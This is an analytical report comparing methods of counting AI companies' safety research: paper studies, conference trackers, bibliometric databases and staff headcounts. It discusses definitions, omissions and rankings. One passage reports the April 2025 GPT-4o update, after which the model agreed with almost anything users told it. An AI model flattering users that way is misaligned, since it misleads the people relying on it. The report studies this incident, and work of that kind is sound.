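The first version of the study included 61 papers, and three of its eight categories were empty. Delaney and colleagues then found that a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers from the arXiv search. They apologised and issued a corrected version with 19 more papers, an increase of 31%. One of the three empty categories turned out to have at least one paper. The correction changed the total by almost twice as much as leaving out all ten robustness papers would.

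In the corrected version, the heading and the percentages give 19 interpretability papers, but the passage about Anthropic refers to 12 out of 17. The 17 may be left over from the first version, in which case Anthropic's 12 could also be out of date. The limits above still hold as long as the correction only added papers, because Anthropic would then have at least 12 of the 19.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers found missing

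Stein-Perlman (*IAPS*, 2024) shared the study on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, checked the data against his knowledge of the field and commented that it missed about half of his company's interpretability output from the period. Oscar Delaney, the study's lead author, asked him which papers were missing.

Conmy listed three papers that he considered clear omissions. He added two blog posts by his team, which he thought were of a similar standard to Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", informal research notes that the study had counted. He also thought the human feedback category was very broad and included almost any paper about training a finished model that mentioned aligning it. He argued that if that was the standard, the interpretability category should be broad too, and named two more papers that would then qualify.

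Delaney replied that most of these papers had not appeared in either of the team's searches. He accepted this as a limitation but declined to add them, since adding papers for one company after a complaint would make the comparison less consistent. On the blog posts, he said the team had counted "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called it a paper. Google DeepMind might have a higher standard for what it calls a paper, but he preferred to follow each company's usage rather than decide for himself what counted as one.

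Delaney's rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company raise its count by labelling short notes as papers. Google DeepMind wrote at most seven of the 19 interpretability papers in the study. Adding the three clear omissions Conmy identified would bring it to ten at most, still behind Anthropic, while adding all seven of his items could bring it to 14 and put it ahead. But nobody searched Anthropic's or OpenAI's output with the same inside knowledge, and a similar check might have found missing papers there too.

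Other readers doubted that paper counts were worth much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that counting papers was not a good strategy. He thought research outside the companies was competitive with research inside them, and that outsiders had probably contributed more to safety after accounting for quality. Stein-Perlman also called counting crude, partly because it can miss valuable work that isn't a paper, but he saw the study as a useful first step towards measuring the value of each company's research. Another reader asked for a flowchart showing how many papers the team found and rejected at each stage, which would have made omissions easier to trace.

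Others used the results despite these doubts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) included the study's chart in the evidence for reviewers who graded the companies, with a warning that the number of publications is a crude measure. It also noted that a Google DeepMind researcher had reported that some work was missing.

The study did not cover Meta, so the Future of Life Institute looked at the company's publication lists and found 21 items going back to 2010. Nineteen were about "integrity", and many of those dealt with problems in Meta's current products. Meta's total therefore depends heavily on whether product work counts as safety research.

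### How the mix of research has changed since

Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted, based on their analysis of incentives, that companies would do somewhat more research on honesty, unlearning, power-seeking and the control of untrusted AIs. They thought that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside funding. One reader asked why control was not in the second group, since the companies had published nothing on it and had little commercial reason to. The team had explained in the study that companies would be more likely to take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising.

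Delaney and colleagues did not expect the large categories, including robustness, to shrink much. Later data on AI research as a whole suggest that robustness and related subjects have grown. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. Agent foundations, a theoretical subject that the 2024 study included under safety by design, almost disappeared.

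These figures are not directly comparable with the IAPS categories. They cover the whole field rather than three companies, and the group that grew to 60% includes subjects such as threat modelling that may not be about products. *Whose Safety?* attributes the shift to large language models, since research on attacking and safeguarding models grew as companies released chatbots. Companies that sell chatbots probably had at least as much reason as anyone to follow that trend. If they did, leaving out robustness would now remove considerably more than the one paper in eight it removes from the 2024 count.

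## The study of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities

Delaney and colleagues left out research on AI systems that are already in use. Strauss and colleagues include it because they think companies neglect it. They work at the AI Disclosures Project, which studies the harms of commercial AI and is part of the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. Their April 2025 working paper compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They found 9,439 papers on generative AI that these institutions published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

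### Why they count reliability

The study's definition covers research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models safer or more reliable, at any stage of a product's life. A paper can qualify for improving reliability alone, even if the researchers wrote it only to benefit customers and never thought about disasters.

Strauss and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, partly because its answers vary with the prompt and the software around it. Other businesses can also build products on a company's model through its API, which lets their software use the model, and these products may lack the filters that the company puts on its own chatbot. They found little or no published research on how many of these businesses install guardrails or how well the guardrails work. Strauss and colleagues expect this gap to become more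 dangerous as agents spread.

The study also treats the pursuit of profit as a source of risk, separate from criminals misusing a model or a model acting on its own. It uses lawsuits to identify harms that need research. Character.ai, for example, faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and developers face nearly 30 lawsuits over copyright.

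Analysts who prefer a narrow count are usually suspicious of reliability research because it helps companies sell products. Strauss and colleagues are suspicious of alignment research for a similar reason. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, describes corporate research as narrowly focused on making products more usable. A company has less to gain from publishing a study of how often its chatbot misleads customers, because the customers' lawyers could use it. On this view, companies are most likely to neglect research on the failures of deployed products, and analysts should count that research.

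The argument is stronger for research that measures failures than for research that fixes them, because a company may well prefer not to publish its chatbot's error rate but has good reason to look for ways to reduce it.

Strauss and colleagues published the study in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026. The new abstract calls the 1,178 papers "AI risk and reliability papers", whereas the working paper's abstract called them "safety and reliability papers". The other changes to the abstract are small. It now describes the companies as "frontier" companies and the eleven institutions as the most influential ones, but the period, the number of papers and the main findings are the same. The label "risk and reliability" arguably suits the collection better, since few people would call a paper on copyright or coding errors safety research. But quoting the two versions side by side could give readers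 the impression that there are two different sets of papers.

### From 9,439 papers to 1,178

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. Strauss and colleagues searched it for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer" (the design behind most language models). The search left out much of Google DeepMind's work in other sciences and robustness research on older kinds of image classifier. Because "transformer" can also mean a type of electrical equipment, the search may have included some engineering papers, probably more from universities than from AI companies.

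OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and incomplete coverage of OpenAI, so the team collected research from both companies' websites and added the papers from the two companies that Delaney and colleagues had found. They counted research blog posts but left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper.

They then filtered the papers in two stages. First, a program searched each title and abstract for any of 23 terms, including "safety", "control", "risk", "testing" and "trust". About half of the papers contained none of the terms and were removed. Next, they used a language model to check whether each remaining paper was really about safety and reliability, which ruled out around two-thirds of them.

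The 23 terms cover some kinds of border work better than others. They include "robustness" and "evaluation" but not "reliability", "hallucination", "accuracy" or "agent". A paper on hallucination could pass only if it contained a listed term. Many probably do, since researchers often write about the "evaluation" or "mitigation" of hallucinations. But a paper on making answers more factual by having a model look things up could be excluded before reaching the language model.

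The language model's instructions were also slightly stricter than the definition in the main text, which joins reducing harm and improving reliability with "and/or" where the instructions use "and". A model that followed them literally could have rejected papers that were only about reliability. The working paper does not report checking the model's decisions against those of human readers. It also names three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that sorted the papers, so anyone repeating the work would need to consult the code, which the team published.

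A language model also put each of the 1,178 papers into one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Performance benchmarks, audits, and robustness to minor changes |
| Alignment | Making models functional, helpful and harmless; deception and power-seeking |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Addictive, persuasive or flattering products; misuse for commercial gain |
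| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups of people |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Failures of single agents and of groups of agents |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their answers |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and company disclosures |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, data poisoning, theft of models, and loss of privacy |

No category covers factual accuracy, so papers on hallucination are scattered across the categories. Papers on robustness to small, innocent changes in a prompt belong under testing, while those on robustness to deliberate attacks belong under privacy and security. The alignment category includes RLHF and anything else that makes a model more helpful. An analyst therefore cannot turn this broad count into a narrow one by deleting a category or two, although that roughly works for the 80 papers that Delaney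 and colleagues collected.

Performance benchmarking is the most surprising inclusion. A harder mathematics test measures what a model can do, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would treat progress on it as progress in capabilities. A paper introducing such a test could pass the first stage by containing the word "benchmarking". It would then count as safety research if the language model classified measuring performance as a way to make models more reliable.

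### Safety's share of the papers

The table below gives the totals after fractional authorship, which is why they are smaller than the raw counts.

| | Safety and reliability | Other generative AI | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12.2% |

Strauss and colleagues misleadingly label the figures of 1,272 and 3,140 "All Generative AI", although they exclude the safety papers. The raw counts confirm this. The row with the same label has 2,157 papers for companies and 6,104 for universities, which add up to 9,439 only with the 1,178 safety papers included. Dividing 255 by 1,272 would give a share of 20% for the companies, which is more than three percentage points too high.

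Without fractional authorship, 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers (15.1%) are safety papers, compared with 795 of the universities' 6,899 (11.5%). The companies' share is also higher with fractional authorship. However, this is weak evidence that companies care more about safety, since universities study many uses of language models that are unrelated to building them.

### Recounting with hallucination in and out

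Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with particular risks. Their "accuracy" search looked for hallucinations, coding errors and factual errors. It matched 24 papers from companies and 28 from universities, counted by fractional authorship. The sorting process had classed 55% of the matching papers as safety research and excluded the rest.

The 55% is for companies and universities together, so a rough recount has to assume that it holds for each group separately. If it does, about 13 of the companies' 24 accuracy papers are already in the safety total and about 11 are outside it.

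| | Accuracy papers all removed | As published | Accuracy papers all added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15.8% | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| Universities | 11.8% | 12.2% | 12.6% |

The companies' share changes by about 1.6 points between the first and last columns, roughly as much as it does when fractional authorship replaces a plain count. The companies stay four to five points ahead of the universities throughout.

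Even if the assumption is wrong, the share would change little. If all 24 of the companies' papers were already in the safety total, removing them would lower the share to 15.1%. If none were, adding them would raise it to 18.3%. The search terms are a more serious limitation because they would miss a paper that discussed "truthfulness" or "factuality" without mentioning hallucinations or errors. The real effect of counting this work is therefore probably larger.

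### Comparing the five developers

The developers' order depends heavily on whether one counts papers or citations. The table shows the totals for generative AI as a whole alongside the companies' order in Strauss and colleagues' charts of safety research.

| Developer | All generative AI papers | Rank by safety papers | All generative AI citations | Rank by safety citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
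| Google DeepMind | 969 | 1 | 69,453 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 2 | 8,127 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 3 | 11,973 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 4 | 17,709 | 2 |
| Meta | 64 | 5 | 12,584 | 5 |

Anthropic has the fewest citations of the five companies for generative AI research overall, but the most for safety research. Other researchers evidently read its safety papers a great deal. But citations also reflect a company's prominence. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate papers were several times more likely than academic ones to be among the 1% most cited, even after they accounted for subject matter.

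The chart of safety papers does not give a total for each company, but the companies' ranking sets some limits. The vertical axis is marked only up to 100, so Google DeepMind, which has the tallest bar, presumably has fewer than 150 safety papers. The other four companies would then have at least 105 of the 255 corporate papers, and Anthropic, which has the most of those four, would have at least 26. Safety papers would therefore make up at least 42% of Anthropic's 62 papers, compared with about 15% at most for Google DeepMind. Microsoft has no more safety papers than Anthropic, so its share is at most 62 out of 369, or 17%.

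If the assumption about the 55% holds, hallucination papers could not close the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even if all 13 accuracy papers in the corporate safety total were Anthropic's, removing them would leave the company with at least 13 safety papers, or 21% of its output. Adding the other 11 to Google DeepMind's total would raise its share by about one point, to between 16% and 17% at most.

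Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to rank against each other. They have almost the same number of papers, and each paper makes up about 1.6 percentage points of either company's total, so reclassifying a few borderline papers could reverse their order. Excluding papers on RLHF or performance benchmarks could change the comparison more than excluding those on hallucination, because the companies concentrate on alignment and testing.

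#### The missing InstructGPT paper

The ranking by citations has a large error. Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote that their data seems to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that was trained with RLHF to follow instructions. The paper has about 13,000 citations, and all its authors were at OpenAI. The dataset contains an earlier version, but with no citations.

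InstructGPT is missing from the sample. Adding its 13,000 citations to OpenAI's recorded 17,709 would raise the company's total by 73%. The paper has more citations than all of Anthropic's generative AI papers combined, so counting it as alignment research would move OpenAI from second place to first in the safety ranking. Omitting it affects the citation ranking much more than any choice about how to count the sample's hallucination papers.

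Whether the paper should count depends on whether an analyst counts RLHF. An analyst who excluded RLHF would deliberately leave the paper out, and OpenAI would lose the lead the paper gives it. But that analyst would also have to exclude some of Anthropic's best-known work, because Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with bringing both companies to prominence. It is uncertain which of the two would then come first.

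#### Different sources for different companies

Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate Meta, because they did not collect papers from its website. Their 64 Meta papers average 196 citations each, compared with 72 for Google DeepMind's, which may mean the search found mainly Meta's better-known work. Meta's last place on both safety rankings is therefore weak evidence that it does less safety work than the others.

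The comparison is also uneven in its sources. Anthropic's record comes only from websites and the dataset of Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI's comes from those sources and OpenAlex, and the other three companies' records come from OpenAlex alone. An informal research post can therefore count for Anthropic or OpenAI, but a similar post on a Google DeepMind blog normally cannot. The team also left out the Google DeepMind papers that Delaney and colleagues had found. Nearly all of those would have been safety papers, so omitting them tends to lower Google DeepMind's share relative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

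This study also uses a broader definition of "Google DeepMind". It covers all of Google, including DeepMind, for the full period from 2020, whereas Delaney and colleagues included Google Brain only from April 2023. The broader definition brings in researchers who work on ordinary Google products. For example, the dataset has only four papers on moderation and filtering, and two of them are about reviewing the content of Google's advertisements.

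### Do companies neglect deployed systems?

The study's best-known finding is that only 4% of the companies' papers deal with high-risk uses of AI. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers in eight areas: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, accuracy, disclosure, copyright, and behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. They found 67 papers from companies and 217 from universities, which was 6% of the universities' papers.

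Accuracy accounts for 24 of the companies' 67 papers, more than a third. Without accuracy papers, the companies' figure falls to about 3% and the universities' to about 5%. Relative to their total output, companies publish about twice as often as universities on accuracy, but less than half as often on medicine and misinformation. This fits the view that companies favour research on failures that their customers notice, although the numbers are small.

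A keyword search is a crude way to find research on risk. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. It would also pick up a paper on how well a model writes hospital notes, even if the paper didn't cover what could go wrong. The language model had classed only 26% of the matching medical papers and 18% of the matching financial papers as safety research.

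The AI Disclosures Project's summary overstates the finding when it says that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product's release. The remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, about five in six of which are not safety papers. Applying the safety rate for each of the eight areas to the companies' papers gives roughly 30 safety papers on high-risk uses, or about 12% of the companies' 255 safety papers. That is still a small share, but it is three times what the summary implies.

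Strauss and colleagues used two language models to identify which of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantially with systems in use, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. Both models left many papers unclassified, and one assigned most of its unclassified papers to the period before release only after further prompting. The result supports the view that most testing happens before release, but the percentages are not reliable.

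Research on agents is almost absent from the companies' safety papers, even though the study has a category for it, so how an analyst classifies agent guardrails barely affects this count. However, the data ends in March 2025, and companies have released far more agents since then.

### Work that companies do but do not publish

A company may publish few papers on a subject because it does little work on it or because it keeps the work private. Some of Strauss and colleagues' evidence suggests secrecy. They note that companies revise their models after hostile testing and feedback from users, which is safety and reliability work even if they publish no paper about it. Their count also misses tests that companies report only in system cards. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. Google DeepMind's output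 of generative AI papers fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than that of any other institution in the study except Meta, whose figures are doubtful.

According to the study, companies hold detailed records of what users ask, how models answer and which safeguards are triggered, but publishing an analysis of these records could help people who want to sue them. If that is right, a company would publish little about its deployed products however much it studied them. In that case, the small number of such papers is poor evidence of how much companies invest, although it is good evidence that outsiders have little information to work with.

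An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 supports both explanations. After an update to GPT-4o, users complained that the model agreed with almost anything they told it. In its review of the episode, quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI said it was researching matters such as users' emotional reliance on its models. The 1,178 papers include none from any company on addiction or relationships with chatbots, so a paper count would not have included this work. But OpenAI also said that the research was not yet part of its process for releasing models, and that it had no specific test for flattery at that stage.

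The AI Disclosures Project blames the episode on competition for market share, which it says led OpenAI to release the update despite conflicting test results. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, considers it an honest technical mistake with no commercial motive. If Lambert is right, the incident is weaker evidence that commercial pressure keeps companies from studying their products in use.

Anthropic has published one tool for this kind of study, Clio, which analyses people's conversations with its model Claude while protecting their privacy. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio covers Anthropic's own app but not businesses' use of Claude through the API, so even a company that publishes its methods may be monitoring only part of what its models do.

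The study proposes that companies give outsiders graded access to three kinds of record: summaries of activity, detailed traces of how a system handled a request, and documents describing each model's version, training and known limits. Approved academics would see samples, auditors would see more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits. The records would show how often deployed models fail and whether the guardrails work. They would not show how many people a company employs to prevent failures, which is easier to estimate from its staff than from its papers.

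## The 2026 tracker of machine-learning conference papers

Strauss and colleagues stopped collecting papers in March 2025. The AI Safety Research Tracker runs into 2026 and uses a narrower definition of safety than theirs. Its results appear in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. The 2026 figures come from only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS meets late in the year.

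Delaney and colleagues missed papers whose titles lacked their search terms. The tracker's compilers avoided this by collecting every accepted paper before deciding which were about safety. However, these conferences reject at least 70% of submissions, and a lot of safety work is never submitted to them. The compilers acknowledge that a large part of safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. They describe the tracker as a picture of how safety is entering mainstream AI research, rather than a study of the whole safety field.

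### The border between safety and truthfulness

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class is labeled "frontier & misalignment", where "frontier" refers to the most advanced AI systems. The other classes are ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and "truthfulness, reliability & XAI". XAI, or explainable AI, is work on giving people understandable reasons for a system's decisions.

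A paper on making a chatbot hallucinate less doesn't count as safety research, but a paper on defending the same chatbot against jailbreaks can. Agent guardrails have no class of their own and would most likely fall under safeguards, one of 17 subdomains into which the model sorted the safety papers.

The compilers call the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics "inherently fuzzy". They revised the model's instructions several times. They also published the full rubric and the model's reasoning on each paper, so readers can look up doubtful cases. They do not report how often human readers agreed with the model.

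Interpretability may be harder to place than hallucination because it is closely related to explainable AI, which the tracker leaves out. A paper on why a network classified an X-ray as abnormal could reasonably go in either class. Interpretability is also the largest subdomain of safety, with 657 papers. If the model had classed a third of them as explainable AI, safety would have lost 219 papers, more than the safeguards subdomain contains.

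The model also scored each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it deals with safety. An analyst could use these scores to give borderline papers partial credit, much as Stein-Perlman had hoped to do with expert ratings. But the scores do not measure how much a paper reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The compilers wanted to include such a measure, but found that language models judged it poorly and that even human judgements could conflict. They accept that some of the papers they count are only vaguely connected to realistic risks.

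### Counting with and without border work

The model classed 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2% of the total. More than 90% of them date from 2024 or later.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
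| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing conference probably makes little difference to the 2026 share, since safety's share is similar at all three.

Three subdomains contain most of the work on the border between safety and product reliability: adversarial robustness (298 papers), safeguards (199), and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Alignment training (457) may also contain such work, because it presumably includes RLHF.

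| Papers counted as safety | Number | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 subdomains | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without safeguards | 2,129 | 3.8% |
| Without adversarial robustness | 2,030 | 3.6% |
| Without those two or red-teaming | 1,545 | 2.8% |
| Without alignment training either | 1,088 | 2.0% |

Leaving out robustness, red-teaming and safeguards removes a third of the safety papers in the tracker. In the 2024 study of three companies, leaving out robustness removed only an eighth, while leaving out human feedback removed about three times as much. The tracker has more papers on attacks and defences (783) than on alignment training (457). The two sources' categories don't match exactly, but the difference fits the growth in research on attacking and protecting chatbots since 2024.

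Border work cannot account for all of the growth in safety papers. Even if all 783 border papers had appeared in 2026, the other 216 safety papers from that year would still make up 1.8% of the total, more than five times the share in 2019. The narrow share for 2026 is almost certainly higher than 1.8%, because adversarial robustness was already the largest subdomain between 2020 and 2022. If a third of the 2026 safety papers are border work, as in the data as a whole, the narrow share is about 5.5%.

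A broad count would add hallucination and reliability papers to the 2,328 safety papers. The tracker's summary gives no total for the class that contains them, but every 558 papers added would raise safety's overall share by one percentage point. If the class were as large as safety, adding all of it would double the share to 8.3%. Adding the whole class would overstate product-reliability work, though, because it also includes explainability papers. An analyst who wanted only the hallucination papers would have to pick them out one by one.

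### Who gets credit for a conference paper

To identify the organisations behind the safety papers, the compilers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention, and chose the organisation that probably led the work.

The tracker counts a paper as led by a company only if the company's own researchers led it. A paper by several university authors and one Google DeepMind employee does not count as led by Google DeepMind, but it does count among papers with any Google DeepMind affiliation. Counting fractional authorship would give a total between the two.

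| Developer | Papers with any affiliated author | Papers it led |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 42 |
| OpenAI | 74 | 42 at most |
| Anthropic | 51 | 42 at most |

The limits for OpenAI and Anthropic follow from the overall ranking of lead organisations. MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42, so no other organisation can have led more than 42.

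Counting only the papers that Google DeepMind led cuts its total by 61%, much more than removing a third of its papers as border work would. Google DeepMind has the most papers of the three developers when any affiliation counts, and it is first or tied for first on led papers. OpenAI has 23 more papers than Anthropic when any affiliation counts, but the limits on the led counts allow either company to have led more.

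The rule for deciding which organisation led a paper is also less generous to companies than to other organisations. The compilers credited fellowship programmes such as MATS even if a paper mentioned them only in the acknowledgements, and they were deliberately lax in crediting other non-corporate organisations. Some papers count as Mila's, for example, because a member of the institute co-wrote them or mentored their authors. The compilers did not credit Anthropic or Google DeepMind on this basis, and say both companies' shares would rise significantly if they had.

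Counting any affiliation can overstate a company's investment, because the company can get a full paper's credit for contributing one co-author to a project that a university or a foundation paid for. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, more than have a Google DeepMind author. An estimate of who invests in safety research would have to include such funders, but a count of authors leaves them out.

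The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, for example when a paper thanked a mentor deep in an appendix. If the omissions were spread evenly, correcting them would raise all three developers' counts by about the same proportion and leave their order unchanged, but companies that do more mentoring are probably undercounted more.

#### Would removing border work change the order?

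The tracker's summary does not divide each developer's papers by subdomain, but the gaps between their totals show how unevenly border work would have to be distributed to change the ranking. Among papers with any affiliated author, excluding border work would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI only if OpenAI had at least 24 more border papers than Anthropic. If a third of OpenAI's 74 papers (about 25) were border work, Anthropic could have at most one. OpenAI would overtake Google DeepMind only if Google DeepMind had at least 34 more border papers than OpenAI. Both reversals are possible, but neither is likely unless the companies' research differs much more than the available evidence suggests.

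The choice of venue better explains Anthropic's third place. Strauss and colleagues, who included research from Anthropic's website, ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The tracker's compilers did not search the website, so Anthropic's 51 conference papers are a poor guide to how much safety research it does.

Google DeepMind's lead is also only in the number of safety papers. It publishes far more papers overall than the other two, so having about twice as many safety papers as Anthropic does not suggest that it devotes a larger share of its effort to safety.

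The tracker's growth figures are even less informative about the companies. Together, the three account for at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 10%, and fewer if some papers have authors from more than one of them. About 600 papers have a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 whose full text the compilers could retrieve did. Most of the growth in safety research at these conferences is coming from elsewhere, so it is not evidence that AI developers are investing more.

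### A broader count at the same conferences

Stanford HAI counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including the tracker's three. Its 2026 AI Index reports 1,521 such papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 the year before. The definition requires AI systems to be safe, fair and beneficial and to perform as intended, and explicitly includes reliability, factuality and robustness. One of its examples of robustness, a food chain using AI to predict customer demand during bad weather, concerts and sporting events, is product-reliability work with little connection to serious harm.

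The count may miss some work on hallucination and reliability, even though the definition includes it. Stanford HAI finds papers by keyword and reports four subtopics: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. None of these is specifically about hallucination or reliability.

In 2025, responsible AI made up 7.6% to 8.0% of papers at each of the tracker's three conferences, compared with 6.1% for the tracker's safety class. The two definitions give fairly similar shares for recent papers but very different trends. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI's share has been flat since 2019, while the tracker shows safety's share rising about 25-fold by 2026.

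Both could be right if researchers have moved from one kind of responsible AI to another. Papers on fairness, privacy and explainability count in the AI Index but mostly not in the tracker. The two also seem to treat older robustness research differently. Between 2020 and 2022, Stanford HAI found 668 papers on security and safety at its six conferences, while the tracker has only 105 safety papers of any kind from three. The extra conferences explain part of the gap. The tracker's safety class also covers frontier systems and misalignment, so the language model probably put many earlier robustness papers, such as those on image classifiers, in another class.

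The 298 adversarial robustness papers removed in the recount above are only those that the model had already linked to frontier AI. A broad count would also have to include the robustness papers that the model put elsewhere, possibly including some of the DeepMind papers that Steinhardt and Riedel argued about.

By 2025 the tracker's count had overtaken that of the AI Index's security and safety subtopic, with 744 papers at three conferences against 641 at six. Much of the difference is probably interpretability work, which Stanford HAI counts under a separate subtopic for transparency and explainability.

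### Safety's share of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory's estimates extend well beyond conference papers. In April 2024, *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about AI safety, or 2% of AI research. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that there were about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, again around 2%.

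The 2% figure is now out of date. ETO's *AI safety* page reports 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024. These make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share over those six years was about 3%.

ETO's definition is broad, as its own staff say. Besides robustness, it includes explainability, unwanted bias, testing in the setting where a system will operate, and training for users. A paper on helping a self-driving car's cameras cope with fog would probably qualify, but most research on privacy would not.

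To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO had staff at its parent research centre label a sample by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels. It kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles the rule picked out were about safety. ETO then used the rules together to label a much larger set of articles, and trained the final classifier on that set. The 74% minimum applies to individual rules, so the classifier could be more accurate, but ETO acknowledges that some articles in its count are not about safety.

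#### How much comes from the definition and how much from the venue

The tracker's 4.2% is higher than ETO's 3%, despite the tracker's narrower definition, because the tracker includes 2025 and 2026. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of its 31,566 papers, or 1.9%, were safety papers.

| Count, 2019 to 2024 | Definition | Where the papers come from | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Narrower | Three leading conferences | 1.9% |
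| AI Index | Broad | The same three conferences | About 8% |
| ETO | Broad | AI research in English | About 3% |

The AI Index covers the same conferences as the tracker but uses a broader definition, which raises its figure by about six points. ETO also uses a broad definition but searches all AI research, which lowers its figure by about five points relative to the AI Index. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the tracker and ETO report similar figures despite differing in both definition and scope.

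This split is rough because the two broad definitions differ, most clearly on privacy. Excluding privacy would remove at most 248 of the AI Index's 1,521 papers for 2025, lowering its 8% to a little under 7%. The venue would still account for most of the remaining gap. Venue matters even within the AI Index, where responsible AI makes up about 8% of papers at general conferences but 55% at AIES and 67% at FAccT, two conferences devoted to the ethics and social effects of AI.

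#### A different set of leading companies

A broad definition applied to all AI research also changes which companies appear to lead. Microsoft has 326 safety articles in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, IBM has 241, Amazon 194 and Meta 124. Robert Bosch, a German manufacturer of car parts and household appliances, has 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, where Baidu is last with 76.

Bosch sells car parts, so it has reason to study whether AI works dependably on the road, and ETO's definition counts that research. Bosch's place above OpenAI therefore does not mean that it does more to prevent disasters.

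Missing data may lower the counts for OpenAI and Anthropic. ETO warns that it cannot count research that companies don't publish, and that an article without information about its authors' employers may count towards the world total but not towards any company's. Correcting that information can change the counts substantially. ETO's figures for 2018 to 2023 implied about 13,500 safety articles with American authors, but those for 2019 to 2024 show only 11,829, even though American output grew by 66% over the later period. The fall must come mainly from changes to the data, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that the new edition has more accurate affiliations.

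## Counting staff: which employees work on safety

Paper counts miss research that a company keeps private, but its employees are harder to hide because many describe their jobs on LinkedIn. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, used such descriptions in her 18 March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, to estimate how many people work on safety at four leading developers. The companies had declined her request for their own figures.

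### Olson's estimate of 373 people

Mint also published the column in full as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. The firm identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Together, these companies have more than 11,000 employees by the same estimate, so safety staff make up at most 3.4%.

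Anthropic is the only company with its own figure in the column, 119, which leaves 254 people for the other three together. Olson does not give Anthropic's total workforce, so her figures are not enough to calculate its safety share. That share would be above the average for the four companies if Anthropic employed fewer than about 3,500 of their 11,000 people.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they don't drive users into psychosis. It also considered people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so counting them would add people to the safety count who aren't in the employee total, and few of them can be working on safety full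 time.

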